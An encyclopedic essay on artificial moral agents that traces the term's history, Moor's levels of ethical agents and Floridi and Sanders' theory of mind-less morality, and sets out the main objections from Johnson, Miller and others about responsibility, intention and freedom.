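# Artificial moral agents: how researchers received the idea, the objections, and the replies

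## What is meant by an artificial moral agent

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine that, according to those who use the term, makes moral judgments and acts on them without a person directing it at the time. It may be a robot or only software. Researchers disagree about what more the term implies, and much of the dispute about such machines stems from that disagreement. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the field that studies whether and how machines can behave or reason ethically. Anderson and Anderson, in their edited collection *Machine Ethics*, distinguish ethics for machines from ethics for the people who use them. For example, a rule against hospital staff looking up a neighbour's records is ethics for people, while a program that decides for itself whether to show a record to the patient's daughter would need some ethics of its own.

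Philosophers distinguish moral agents from moral patients. A moral agent is a being whose actions we can judge right or wrong and whom, on most accounts, we can hold responsible for them. A moral patient is a being that an agent can wrong or benefit. If a woman leaves her dog in a hot car, she is a moral agent who has done wrong, and the dog is a moral patient. If the dog gets out and bites someone, the owner may have to answer for the bite, but we don't think the dog has behaved immorally. Most adults are both agents and patients, while a newborn baby is only a patient. Whether robots could deserve rights is therefore a question about moral patients, and a machine might be an agent without being a patient. The two ideas are easy to confuse. Colin Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, recalled that some people, on hearing of artificial moral agents, assumed that the topic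 must be robot rights.

### Where the term came from

Moral machines of a sort existed before the term "artificial moral agent". In *Artificial Morality*, Danielson (1992) entered computer programs called "moral robots" in tournaments of games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Danielson's programs could communicate and test one another's principles, so cooperative programs could find similar partners, and the moral programs did better than their amoral competitors. Danielson was arguing against the standard theory of rational choice, which leaves little room for moral constraint. An encyclopedia entry also called *Artificial Morality* connects this work with Robert Axelrod's studies of the repeated Prisoner's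 Dilemma, and observes that Axelrod did not have to model full human moral decision making because he used an abstract game. The programs also received the payoffs as numbers, so they did not have to work out from a messy situation who might be hurt.

Allen, a philosopher of mind who had worked mostly on animal cognition, had just been invited to write for an artificial intelligence (AI) journal. He took on the problem of how to make a machine behave ethically, which a well-known figure in AI had listed among the topics on which philosophers might help. Gary Varner, an ethicist, and Jason Zinser joined him as co-authors. "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" appeared in 2000, with a title that plays on Kant's *Prolegomena to Any Future Metaphysics*.

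Their programme began with the technical question of whether a machine could compute what Kant's or Jeremy Bentham's ethics requires. Kant has the agent ask whether everyone could act on the principle behind the action. Bentham has the agent add up pleasures and pains. Both sound like procedures, which is what a programmer wants, but the consequences Bentham's agent must count have no natural end, and there is not enough time to compute them all. The paper also proposed a "moral Turing test", which a machine passes if people cannot tell from its conversation about morality that it is a machine.

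Allen has defended the word "artificial" by comparing artificial moral agents to artificial sweeteners, which sweeten without being sugar. Engineered agents will differ from natural ones, and the label is meant to remind us of our part in shaping them. It also allows for psychological differences. Some ethical theorists see the conflict between selfish inclination and duty as the central problem of moral agency, but a machine may have no selfish inclinations to overcome.

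A research community formed around the subject in 2005, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics. Anderson and Anderson (2007) report in *The status of machine ethics* that the symposium brought computer scientists and philosophers together to clarify what the new field was. AAAI distinguished machine ethics from the usual topics of computer ethics, such as hacking and privacy, because machine ethics concerns how machines behave towards their users and other machines. The papers listed by AAAI (2005) cover topics ranging from Asimov's laws of robotics to a "Utilibot", a mobile robot with utilitarian principles.

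Wendell Wallach and Allen then wrote *Moral Machines* (2009), which introduced the idea to general readers. The term "artificial moral agent" is older than the book, though some authors credit the book with coining it. The term appears in the title of the 2000 paper, and Deborah Johnson's *Computer systems* (2006) lists three publications that use it. In *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, Wallach claims that he and Allen coined a different term, "(ro)bots", to cover both physical robots and software agents.

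### Moor's four levels

Few of these writers meant that a machine would be a moral agent in exactly the way a person is. Many of them use a scale from the philosopher James Moor to describe how close a machine comes. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* starts with the ethical impact agent, which is any machine whose operation does people good or harm, whether intended or not. This level describes only a machine's effects, not how it works inside. A kettle that can scald your hand is an ethical impact agent. Another example is a program with the millennium bug, which stored years as two digits and so misread every date after 1999. Moor counts it as an ethical impact agent until the end of the century and an unethical one afterward, though nobody had changed its code.

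An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design. A cash machine, for example, checks the account and hands over the right sum, as an honest bank clerk would, but its engineers did the moral thinking and it contains no representation of honesty. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical considerations and uses them to choose what to do. An example is a program that advises a doctor whose patient has refused treatment, and that weighs respect for the patient's choice against the harm of leaving the illness untreated. When these duties conflict, the program has to find a reasonable resolution. In Moor's terms, this program acts from ethics, while the cash machine only acts according to it. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, does what an explicit one does and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that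 are about something).

Moor recommended that researchers aim for explicit ethical agents, because he thought full ones might never exist and settling for implicit ones would mean being "content with too little".

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, argue that a kettle is not an agent because it does not act in any meaningful sense. They reserve "artificial moral agent" for Moor's explicit and full agents. They also divide explicit agents by scope, since a weapons controller that applies the rules of war would be no help to a family doctor worried about confidentiality. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, goes further and argues that only full ethical agents are agents at all. Formosa and Ryan's objection affects only Moor's use of the word "agent", because his lower levels still describe real differences between machines. If Wandmacher is right, the term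 "artificial moral agent" does not fit the project as a whole.

The border between implicit and explicit agents is harder to draw than the examples suggest. Moor expects an explicit agent to apply general principles to particular cases, but also allows that it might learn its ethics by training a neural network, a program that adjusts itself to examples. Formosa and Ryan likewise count a network trained on ethical data as potentially explicit. Yet such a network may contain no identifiable principles. The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy raised a related objection in 2011, after Allen wrote in *The Future of Moral Machines* of machines capable of following moral principles. Dancy thought that this built an optional theory into the statement of the problem. He argued that people who understand negligence can recognise it case by case without general criteria. On this view, we want a machine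 that picks the option a wise or virtuous person would pick, whether or not it contains principles. Allen conceded much of this, and replied that principles such as "maximise well-being" were rules of thumb. If Dancy is right, Moor's explicit agents must include machines that have learned to judge cases without principles, and it becomes difficult to say what is explicit about their ethics.

Even so, the scale remains in use. Czyszczoń (2025) examines whether its four categories are still useful for regulation under the European Union's AI Act.

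### Operational and functional morality

Wallach and Allen prefer degrees to levels. They place a machine along two dimensions: autonomy, or how much it can do without a person, and ethical sensitivity, or how far it can take ethically relevant facts into account. In the example that Yale Scientific gives from Wallach's work, a hammer has no autonomy and no sensitivity of any kind. A thermostat can register the temperature and turn on the furnace by itself.

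A machine has operational morality when its designers have made the moral decisions for it. This works in closed settings with few options, where the designers can foresee each situation and decide the right response in advance. A machine with functional morality has some ability of its own to detect what matters ethically and choose accordingly. According to Philosophy Now's *The Conscience Of The Machine*, this ability becomes necessary once engineers can no longer predict how a system will respond to new inputs. Allen says the distinction between operational and functional morality was never meant to be strict.

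In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) use a story about a credit card to show why they thought artificial moral agents would soon be needed. Allen had driven from Texas to California and tried to buy fuel near the Pacific coast. The card company's computer detected a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home, with no spending along the way, and blocked the card. Allen had to phone a person to have the block removed. The computer had enough autonomy to refuse the purchase but no means of considering how the refusal might affect him. The consequences were minor in this case, but Allen, Wallach and Smit ask how we would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation.

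Functional morality sets a fairly low bar for moral agency. The review of *Moral Machines* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes the book's formula that moral agents regulate their behaviour in light of the harms they may cause and the duties they may neglect. The reviewer approves, because requiring full conscious agency would have ruled machines out from the start. Critics can fairly reply that the formula admits machines by leaving out whatever they lack. Allen is more cautious, using the word "functional" to concede that these capacities may fall short of full human moral agency.

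Wallach and Allen also classified the ways of building such a machine. In top-down design, the engineer starts with an explicit theory or code, such as utilitarianism or the Ten Commandments, and derives rules from it. People can then inspect the rules, and the machine can cite one to explain a decision. But it is very hard to write rules that apply unambiguously in every situation, and some rules require more information than any machine could gather.

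In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples or rewards instead of being given rules, or programs compete and the better-behaved ones survive, as in evolution. These machines cope better with unforeseen situations, but once they grow complex, their makers may be unable to explain the machines' behavior.

A hybrid design trains a machine's quick reactions from the bottom up and uses explicit principles to review the results. If the review shows that the machine has hurt someone, the machine can retrain its reactions or revise the principles. Allen gives the example of borrowing a tool. "Never borrow without asking" is a poor rule for a robot because the robot should sometimes borrow the tool anyway, and judging when requires the sensitivity to context that learning supplies. In the Carnegie Council interview *Any Progress in Building Moral Machines*, Allen traces the hybrid proposal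 to the 2000 paper. Allen has also admitted that a machine able to revise its own ethics after the fact is perhaps where the project becomes science fiction.

### Two meanings and three questions

The ordinary notion of a moral agent covers both how an agent decides what to do and whether it can be blamed afterwards. "Artificial moral agent" therefore has at least two meanings: a machine that reasons about ethics, and a machine that is answerable for what it does. Suppose a care robot weighs a patient's wish to be left alone against the danger of a missed dose and decides to leave her alone, and she dies. The robot is an artificial moral agent in the first sense, because it reasoned about ethics and acted on the result. It is one in the second sense only if her family could properly blame the robot itself, as they might blame a nurse, and not just the hospital or the manufacturer.

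Most people who set out to build such machines had the reasoning sense in mind. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, who oppose the project, define the machines in the same way, as robots that reason morally, without real-time human input, about more than safety and security (quoted in Formosa and Ryan). Moor thought that a robot short of full ethical agency could be only causally responsible, and that a faulty one should be repaired or reprogrammed. Allen and colleagues aimed to get machines to act "as if" they were moral agents, and put off the question of whether any machine could really be one. They could hardly have settled it, since they disagreed among themselves about whether a computer with the right program would have a mind.

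Johnson noticed in 2006 that the term is ambiguous, though the two senses she describes differ slightly from those just given. In her strong sense, a computer would be a moral agent comparable to a human one. In her weak sense, it is an agent roughly as an estate agent is, doing a task on someone's behalf, and what it does has moral consequences. A cash machine is an agent in the weak sense even though it reasons about nothing, so this sense requires much less than Moor's category of explicit agents. Her complaint applies to both ways of drawing the distinction, because a program might be able to weigh duties even if it lacks free will and nobody could blame it. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders, who argue that a moral agent need not have a mind, build this distinction into their theory by separating the source of a bad act from whoever deserves blame for it.

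Allen took seriously the worry that calling machines "agents" helps people disown their technology, but replied that the phrase might be jarring enough to make users wary. Allen offered no evidence for this guess about psychology.

With the meanings apart, three questions also come apart. Can there be artificial moral agents? Are there any now? Should anyone build them?

Critics have less reason to deny that a machine could be a moral agent in the reasoning sense. Formosa and Ryan imagine a driverless car that, when a crash is unavoidable, counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the lane with fewer, because that will maximise total happiness. They think engineers could probably build a very simple version already, and that it would count as an explicit ethical agent, though a crude one. Whether a machine could be answerable is far more contentious, because it depends on what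 responsibility requires and whether a machine could ever meet those requirements.

Once the term is defined, whether any artificial moral agents exist is a factual question, and the answer can change from one decade to the next. Moor wrote in 2009 that sophisticated explicit ethical agents existed only in science fiction. Language models now discuss ethical cases fluently, but to meet Moor's description, the considerations a model can discuss would also have to govern what it does.

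Neither answer settles whether to build them. Moor observes that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose your next meal, but you could still have good reason to want to choose it yourself. Whether to build artificial moral agents may also depend on what the term means. Allen told Dancy that, even if nobody should be trying for full moral agency in machines, showing that nobody should attempt something more limited would take a much more detailed case about the risks.

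## The argument that a moral agent need not have a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, argue that an agent can do good or evil without free will, mental states or responsibility. They call this "mind-less morality". Disputes about moral machines often turn into disputes about whether a computer could ever think or feel, and Floridi and Sanders wanted to avoid that question. They planned to describe people and machines in terms that apply to both, and then see whether any remaining difference justified calling only people moral agents.

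They also wanted to correct an imbalance in ethics. Since the 1960s, environmental ethicists had enlarged the class of moral patients (those that can be wronged) to include animals and eventually the natural environment, but few philosophers had tried to enlarge the class of moral agents (those that can do wrong) beyond people. Companies were the main exception, and even they counted only because their actions could be traced back to the people in them.

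### Levels of abstraction

Philosophers and computer scientists have never agreed on what an agent is. Floridi and Sanders think that no definition will work until people say which features they are considering. They call a chosen set of observable features, each with a range of possible values, a level of abstraction, and any description of a system is given at some such level. In their example, we overhear three people discussing something they never name. Anne, a collector, says it has an anti-theft device, stays in a garage and has had only one owner. Ben, a tinkerer, says the engine is not the original and the leather is worn. Carole, an economist, says it holds its value but spare parts are expensive. They are probably talking about a car. Each describes it accurately at a different level, and a buyer who cared about everything on Anne's and Ben's lists would be using a lower, more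 detailed level than either of them.

Floridi and Sanders treat agency the way Alan Turing treated intelligence. Turing limited what a judge could observe to a typed conversation, then asked what a machine would have to do to pass under those conditions, without defining intelligence. Floridi and Sanders deny that this approach makes all descriptions equally good. We can rank levels by how informative and coherent the resulting models are, how much they explain and how well they fit the data, and two people who share a level can still disagree about the facts.

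### Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability

A system's state at a given level is the set of values of all its observed features at one moment. A change from one state to another is a transition, and a transition rule determines which state comes next, or how likely each possible next state is. A transition is external if it involves input or output, and internal otherwise. Whether a transition counts as internal or external depends on the level. At a level where we can see a car's speed but not its accelerator pedal, its acceleration to 60 miles an hour looks like an internal transition.

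Floridi and Sanders count a system as an agent at a given level if it is interactive, autonomous and adaptable at that level. They add these three requirements because, at a very coarse level, anything that starts a change or has an effect would be an agent, including an earthquake. A system is interactive if it and its environment can act on each other. It is autonomous if it can change state without directly responding to an interaction, so it must have at least two states. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state, so that it appears to learn from experience.

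"Interactive", "autonomous" and "adaptable" have weaker meanings here than usual. A pendulum is autonomous in this sense because it keeps swinging with nobody pushing it, but it is not an agent because in half a minute of video it neither responds to anything nor learns. A company is an agent because it deals with its staff and other firms, makes changes of its own accord and revises its strategy. A paint used to warn engineers of fractures is also an agent at one level. Its electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. An observer who can see the vibrations and the electrical properties, but has no model of how the paint works, will find it interactive, autonomous and adaptable.

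### One program at three levels

Floridi and Sanders work out one example most fully: Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), which Donald Michie built from matchboxes and beads and described in 1961. Menace has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions it can face, and each box contains coloured beads, with one colour for each legal move. To make a move, the operator finds the box that matches the board and draws a bead at random. If Menace loses the game, the operator throws away the bead drawn from each box. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more.

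Suppose the box for the empty board starts with four beads each for a corner, the centre and an edge, the only openings that differ once we allow for symmetry. Menace opens in the centre with probability 4/12, or one in three. In the first game it opens on an edge and loses, so three edge beads remain and the probability of a centre opening rises to 4/11. In the second it opens in the centre and wins, so the centre beads increase from four to seven. The box now holds 14 beads, and the probability of a centre opening is 7/14, or one in two.

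Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond to its opponent and make choices that the board does not dictate. At that level it is interactive and autonomous, but it is not an agent, because the observer cannot tell whether it learns. To someone who watches a long tournament, the results suggest that Menace's transition rule changes with experience, so at that level it is also adaptable and therefore an agent.

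If the observer opens the boxes and reads the instructions, they find that the rule has always been to draw a bead at random from the matching box and then adjust the beads according to the result. Only the numbers of beads have changed, from 4, 4 and 4 to 4, 7 and 3. At this level the beads are part of the machine's state, so Menace has changed its state under a fixed rule, which means it is not adaptable and is no longer an agent.

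For real software, Floridi and Sanders choose the level of abstraction by looking at how people use the software. Users of early programs could read all the code, but companies later hid it, and people came to install programs with a click. They think the appropriate level for such software is one at which the code is hidden. An email filter that learns its user's preferences is an agent at that level.

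It follows that if the company published the filter's code, the filter would stop being an agent for anyone who read it, though it would go on sorting mail as before. The same absurd-sounding result may hold for people. If a neuroscientist could observe the whole state of a brain, learning might turn out to be a change of state under fixed laws, and the person would not be adaptable at that level either. Floridi and Sanders can accept both results because they never say that anything is an agent at every level, but their conclusion about machines then depends heavily on the choice of level.

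### Good and evil as a threshold

An agent in this sense may have nothing to do with morality. Menace, for example, only plays a game. Floridi and Sanders count an agent as a moral agent if it is capable of an action that can cause moral good or evil. They ask us to imagine watching two agents, H and W, through a hospital's security camera. Both record a patient's condition, adjust the room's temperature and revise their procedures according to which treatments have worked. H kills the patient, and W cures her. One is a human being and the other a machine. If we cannot tell which is which at this level, Floridi and Sanders say, we should accept that both are moral agents.

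To judge whether such an agent is good or evil, they use a threshold function, *f*, which takes the values of the observed features, *x*, and returns another value. People choose a tolerance, *t*, the highest value they will accept. The agent is morally good if *f*(*x*) ≤ *t* at all times, and evil if any of its actions breaks that limit. For a thermostat that monitors hospital patients, *f* might measure the gap between how well the patients are and how well we want them to be. For an email filter, it might be the percentage of messages sorted wrongly. With a tolerance of 2 per cent, a filter that sorts 8 of 500 messages wrongly (1.6 per cent) is good, and one that sorts 13 wrongly (2.6 per cent) is evil.

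Organisations are harder to fit into this scheme because we expect them to be honest and offer equal opportunity but have no formula for either. Floridi and Sanders make a similar point about people, whose thresholds we can only partly quantify and usually settle by some form of consensus.

The ethics in this definition comes from whoever picks the function and the tolerance, and Floridi and Sanders acknowledge that people must use ethical judgement to do so. A contributor to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) objects that their notion of moral action applies regardless of who decides what counts as good or evil. Floridi and Sanders could answer that they set out to say what a moral agent is, and that a utilitarian and a Kantian can each supply a different function. This is a fair answer, but it means that a filter that meets its tolerance is good only in the sense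 that a lawnmower can be good, because it does what its users want.

The strict rule about violations also causes trouble. Read literally, the definition makes a nurse an evil agent if she makes one terrible mistake in forty years, because she has broken a threshold. Averaging over time, as the percentage for the email filter does, would avoid this, but then one atrocity might make no difference to the score of an agent that had done thousands of harmless things.

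### Goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility

Floridi and Sanders expected critics to say that their level leaves out something essential, such as goals. They reply that programs can already have goals, so requiring them would not help us tell the hospital machine from the human. They leave goals out because they also want to describe groups and institutions, where good or harm can come from many small acts that nobody coordinates. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) keeps their three criteria but adds a fourth for goal-directed behaviour, since engineers usually design artificial systems to meet some objective. Floridi and Sanders could accept this addition without losing anything.

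A more serious candidate for a requirement of moral agency is having intentional states, such as meaning to do something and knowing that one is doing it. Floridi and Sanders call this "a nice but unnecessary condition". They argue that we should judge agents by what we can observe, because we have no guaranteed access to anyone's mental states. In their view, whether an agent means to act morally matters only later, when we ask whether it is responsible. They add that a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, would still count human beings as sources of good and harm if they turned out to be zombies with no inner life.

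The argument from access is weak. *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory* (Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri, 2026) points out that being unable to observe something directly is no reason to think it doesn't matter. Nobody feels another person's pain, yet that pain is central to how we judge what is done to them. Intentions are also hard to prove, but a court still tries to work out whether a driver hit a cyclist on purpose. The appeal to consequentialism is better, but it will persuade only those who already think an act is good or bad because of its results.

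Floridi and Sanders say that artificial agents are already free in the sense of being non-deterministic. Such an agent could have acted differently had it chosen differently, and it could have chosen differently because it is interactive, informed, autonomous and adaptive. They think this is enough freedom for moral agency and lets them avoid the old debate about determinism. Menace shows how weak this kind of freedom is. It might have moved elsewhere because the operator might have drawn a different bead, but most people who think moral agents need freedom want the choice to be up to the agent and not to chance. And if someone looked closely enough at the operator's hand, the draw might turn out not to be random.

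Floridi and Sanders think that only the objection from responsibility has real strength. They agree that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a program, but they deny that this prevents it from being a moral agent, because they distinguish accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for any good or evil it is the source of. It is also responsible, and so deserves praise or blame, only if it had the right intentional states.

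Their examples are meant to show that we already distinguish being accountable for an act from being responsible for it. Parents correct small children whom they do not yet hold responsible. A search-and-rescue dog saves lives, although for the dog it is a game. Oedipus tried not to kill his father but killed him anyway, and they see him as the source of an evil for which he is not responsible. They would count even a dog that bites someone as a moral agent, because it is accountable for the bite.

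Floridi and Sanders hold that accountability has practical consequences. A harmful program cannot deserve punishment, but people can still censure it by monitoring and modifying it, cutting it off from the network, or deleting it without a backup. Anti-virus programs already offer a similar choice between repairing, quarantining and deleting an infected file. Floridi and Sanders compare re-engineering a machine to raising the banks of a river that floods, which nobody regards as punishing the river.

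But nobody regards the river as a moral agent either, though it causes harm and people alter it to prevent more. If the filter is accountable and the river is not, the difference must lie in the three criteria, above all in adaptability. It is not obvious why learning from experience should make the cause of a harm accountable for it. Learning matters for preventing the next harm, because a system that learns may respond to correction. That is a good reason to treat it differently from a river, but an engineer could accept that reason without any talk of morality.

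Floridi and Sanders argue that enlarging the class of moral agents ends the search for a guilty individual when there may not be one. Teams write software, managers alter the plans, other suppliers provide parts, and other programs may write some of the code. When such a system causes harm, people may be unable to identify a person as the source, but they can still identify the system. Floridi and Sanders do not think this makes human responsibility redundant, and they hold that people who create artificial agents have duties of stewardship. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses their levels of abstraction to show differences between people and computers, and discusses whether a program could change itself so much that its designer was no longer responsible.

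### Who chooses the level, and why

If we grant the level of abstraction at which H and W look alike, it is hard to deny that the machine is a moral agent, so Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller concentrate on the choice of level. In *Un-making artificial moral agents* (2008), they accept that levels of abstraction are useful for particular purposes, but reject using them to decide whether computers are moral agents. People choose a level because they want to do something with the description. Someone repairing Menace needs to see the beads, while someone playing against it needs to see only the board, and neither has chosen a level to find out who should answer for harm.

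The standards that Floridi and Sanders offer for ranking levels do not fill this gap. A model can be informative, coherent and faithful to the data and still leave out the people we are looking for. In the case of the computer that blocked Allen's credit card on the way to California, a description that covers only the customer, the purchase and the refusal is accurate, and may be enough to predict when the card will fail again. At that level, the computer is the source of the refusal. A level that also covers the bank shows that somebody decided which purchases to treat as suspicious and how much inconvenience to customers was acceptable.

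Johnson and Miller think it is dangerous to discuss agency and responsibility at a level of abstraction that hides the people who create and deploy computer systems. They want us to describe these systems in ways that keep them "tethered" to those people. They draw on interpretive flexibility, the idea from the social study of technology that different groups can give the same technology different meanings. In their view, the dispute about autonomous computers is a struggle over what such systems will mean to us, not an attempt to discover their true status. This argument does not depend on Johnson's earlier claim (2006) that computers lack the intentions that moral agents need.

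Critics also accuse Floridi and Sanders of begging the question. As Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri report the charge, morality already has its own level, with its own concepts and criteria. Moving to another level is not enough to widen the class of moral agents, because critics dispute whether a description at that level is still about morality. Floridi and Sanders assume that morality can be described at many levels, and they need an argument for this. Their answers to the four objections partly provide one by trying to show that nothing essential is missing. But if the answer about intentional states fails, as it seems to, their chosen level leaves out something that many people regard as part of morality.

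Floridi and Sanders can reply that we can use both levels, calling the bank's computer accountable at one and looking for the responsible manager at the other. This is logically correct, but Johnson and Miller's fear is about what people will do in practice once they can name a machine as accountable. To that extent, their argument rests on a prediction about human behaviour. If the debate is about which meaning to adopt, Johnson and Miller can argue that it would be unwise to call computers moral agents, but they cannot claim to have discovered that computers are not moral agents.

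Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, criticises the choice of level on different grounds. Floridi and Sanders say that there are "natural" levels at which software that learns a user's voice is an agent. Lucas replies that no levels are natural, and that the one they use for moral agency is too artificial and too simple to count as a natural characterisation of morality. This reply is in tension with Johnson and Miller's charge. If no level is natural, morality may have a customary level but not an inherently correct one, and Floridi and Sanders could propose changing the custom. They would then need to show that their level serves some purpose better, which brings us back to Johnson and Miller's question.

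### Whether the three criteria are enough

Lucas also criticises the threshold functions and the three criteria, and finds the examples particularly problematic. He sets out in a table how interactivity, autonomy and adaptability relate, to suggest where those relationships need strengthening. The relationships are indeed unclear. Floridi notes that if a system stores its transition rules in a visible part of its state, adaptability may follow from the other two criteria. Yet Menace stops being adaptable when the observer can see the beads that determine its moves. The thermostat examples are unclear too. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri's summary of the theory, an ordinary thermostat is adaptable but not autonomous, while Floridi says that a hospital thermostat that also monitors the patients is neither. Different levels of abstraction might explain the difference, but the reader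 has to guess what they are.

The criteria may also count too many things as agents. *From AI to Octopi and Back* argues that an octopus's tentacles satisfy all three but are not agents, because we cannot make sense of their behaviour on its own. Floridi and Sanders could accept the tentacle as an agent at some level, as they accept the paint. But each such concession makes it less surprising, and less informative, that computers also qualify.

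Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri compare the theory with the standard account of agency, which defines an action as behaviour caused by the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions. A system that screens job applicants may treat some of them unfairly, and its output matters morally. But on the standard account the system has not acted, because it does not understand fairness or intend to treat anyone in any particular way. Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability describe complicated behaviour, which Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri think Floridi mistakes for action.

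They also argue that Floridi wrongly moves from the claim that something counts as a moral agent at one level to the claim that it really is one. Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker, they say, does not change what the car is. For Floridi this is not an error, because nothing is an agent apart from some level, so there is no further fact about what the car "really" is. But this reply weakens the conclusion that moral agents include machines. A critic can accept that the car is a moral agent at Floridi's level and still maintain, without contradiction, that it is not one at a level that includes intentions.

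A defender of Floridi might say that the standard account only expresses a prejudice in favour of human beings. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri answer that the link between action and mind comes from an analysis of what an action is. The standard account does not favour humans as such, since it also excludes infants and people with advanced Alzheimer's disease. A defender could still ask why we should accept this analysis if a broader notion of action would be more useful.

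Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri propose that machines can have a moral role rather than moral agency. Their examples are a device that prompts a driver to fasten a seat belt and a program that removes racial or religious discrimination from loan decisions. Much of the disagreement is now about words, since both sides hold that such machines do good and harm, that they are more than neutral tools and that it makes no sense to blame them. The two sides still differ over what to do when no responsible person can be found. Floridi and Sanders are willing to end the search at the machine, while someone who thinks the machine only had a role in what happened has more reason to keep looking for a person.

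### Agency without intelligence

Floridi has defended the theory for two decades. When he restated it under his own name, he kept the three criteria, Menace and the threshold, and described artificial agents as accountable but neither intelligent nor morally responsible. *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (Floridi, 2023) adds a new example, treating large language models such as ChatGPT as agents that act successfully without understanding anything. On this view, engineers have separated the ability to act from the need to be intelligent.

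Floridi now thinks that "artificial agency" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence", according to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a discussion of his 2023 book. The introduction gives the example of a dishwasher, which uses a completely different process from a person but gets plates just as clean, because engineers have enclosed it in a space that suits it. Floridi calls this "enveloping", and thinks that AI succeeds in the same way, because people reshape their surroundings to suit what it can do.

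In 2004, Floridi and Sanders set aside the question of whether machines have minds. Floridi now addresses it in the Moritz College of Law lecture *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, where he holds that AI systems can solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. The 2004 argument does not depend on this claim. If a language model turned out to reason, it could still be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, and its actions could still cause good or evil.

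The other change concerns how far machines resemble us. The hospital example depended on a level of abstraction at which nobody could tell the machine from the human being. But *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) reports that Floridi now treats artificial agency as a type of its own, distinct from the purposefulness of living things, the determinism of mechanisms and the intentionality of human beings. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) takes from him the idea that whether something is an agent is a separate question from what kind of agent it is. The change makes his position easier to accept, because it no longer seems to put an email filter on a par with a nurse. It also means that intentions, which he had left out of the analysis, are now part of what distinguishes human agency.

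Whether a language model meets the 2004 criteria again depends on the level. Developers usually fix its internal settings before release, so in that respect it does not learn from its users. But its answers change with what a user has told it earlier in the conversation. If an observer treats the conversation so far as part of the model's state, the model follows a fixed rule, as Menace does once the boxes are open. If the observer sees only the latest question and answer, the model seems to adapt.

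Some philosophers prefer a narrower notion of agency. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* questions whether these models are agents, and proposes that something is an agent only if things can be "up to" it. That would rule out Menace, because the beads determine its moves, and it would make agency depend again on the kind of freedom that Floridi and Sanders had tried to do without.

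Floridi and Sven Nyholm, a philosopher of technology, disagree about whether to define AI in terms of agency in their chapters of *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli. *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, a talk abstract from PhilTech Talks, recommends a definition that leaves open whether AI technologies are agents. If AI is defined as a form of agency, anyone who asks whether a particular AI system is an agent seems to misuse the word.

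## The objection that machines lack minds and free choice

Floridi and Sanders judge an agent by what an observer can see it do. Most philosophers of action think we also have to ask what lay behind the behaviour. If a man's elbow knocks a vase off a table, whether he acted depends on whether he meant to break it or was pushed. Many critics of artificial moral agents think a machine is always like the man who was pushed, because it has no intentions or because any it seems to have came from its makers.

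### Five conditions for an action

In her 2006 paper, Johnson lists five conditions that behaviour must meet to count as an action and so be open to moral judgement. She takes them from earlier work with the philosopher Thomas Powers.

1. The agent has internal mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and one of them is an "intending to act".
2. There is an outward event, such as a movement of the agent's body.
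3. The internal states cause that event.
4. The event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on a moral patient.

Johnson thinks that computers meet the last four without much difficulty. For example, changes inside a hospital computer might cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, and the patient dies. She rejects the objection that a computer has no real "inside" because all its states are physical. Brain states are physical too, she answers, so the line between inner and outer is no harder to draw for a computer than for a person.

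She argues that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. We can talk as if they did, but that stretches the word "mental" and makes it less clear what moral agency is. She also warns against confusing a model with the thing it represents. Cognitive scientists use computers to model thinking, but a program that models moral thought isn't necessarily an example of it. She finds the mistake understandable because computers also have powerful effects on the world.

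Johnson puts most weight on the intention to act, and argues that a computer would lack it even if we agreed to call its states mental. She imagines two men, John and Jack, with identical beliefs and desires. Both believe that a woman called Mary is about to do something terrible, both want her to stop, and both can see a gun. John shoots her and Jack does nothing. John formed an intention to act and Jack did not, and Johnson attributes this difference to their freedom. She accepts that such freedom is "somewhat mysterious", because nothing determines how a person will use it, but thinks that morality makes no sense without it.

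### Whether freedom has to be undetermined

Defenders of artificial moral agents can try to use this mystery to argue that if human freedom consists in not being determined, a computer whose behaviour is not fully determined might also be free. Some people offer neural networks as examples. Johnson replies that people and computers have very different bodies, and that we cannot know whether a computer's indeterminacy is like ours in the way that matters to morality.

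This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks randomness is enough for freedom. But she concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents, and her argument supports only a weaker conclusion. If we cannot know whether a computer is free in the way we are, we cannot know that no computer ever will be.

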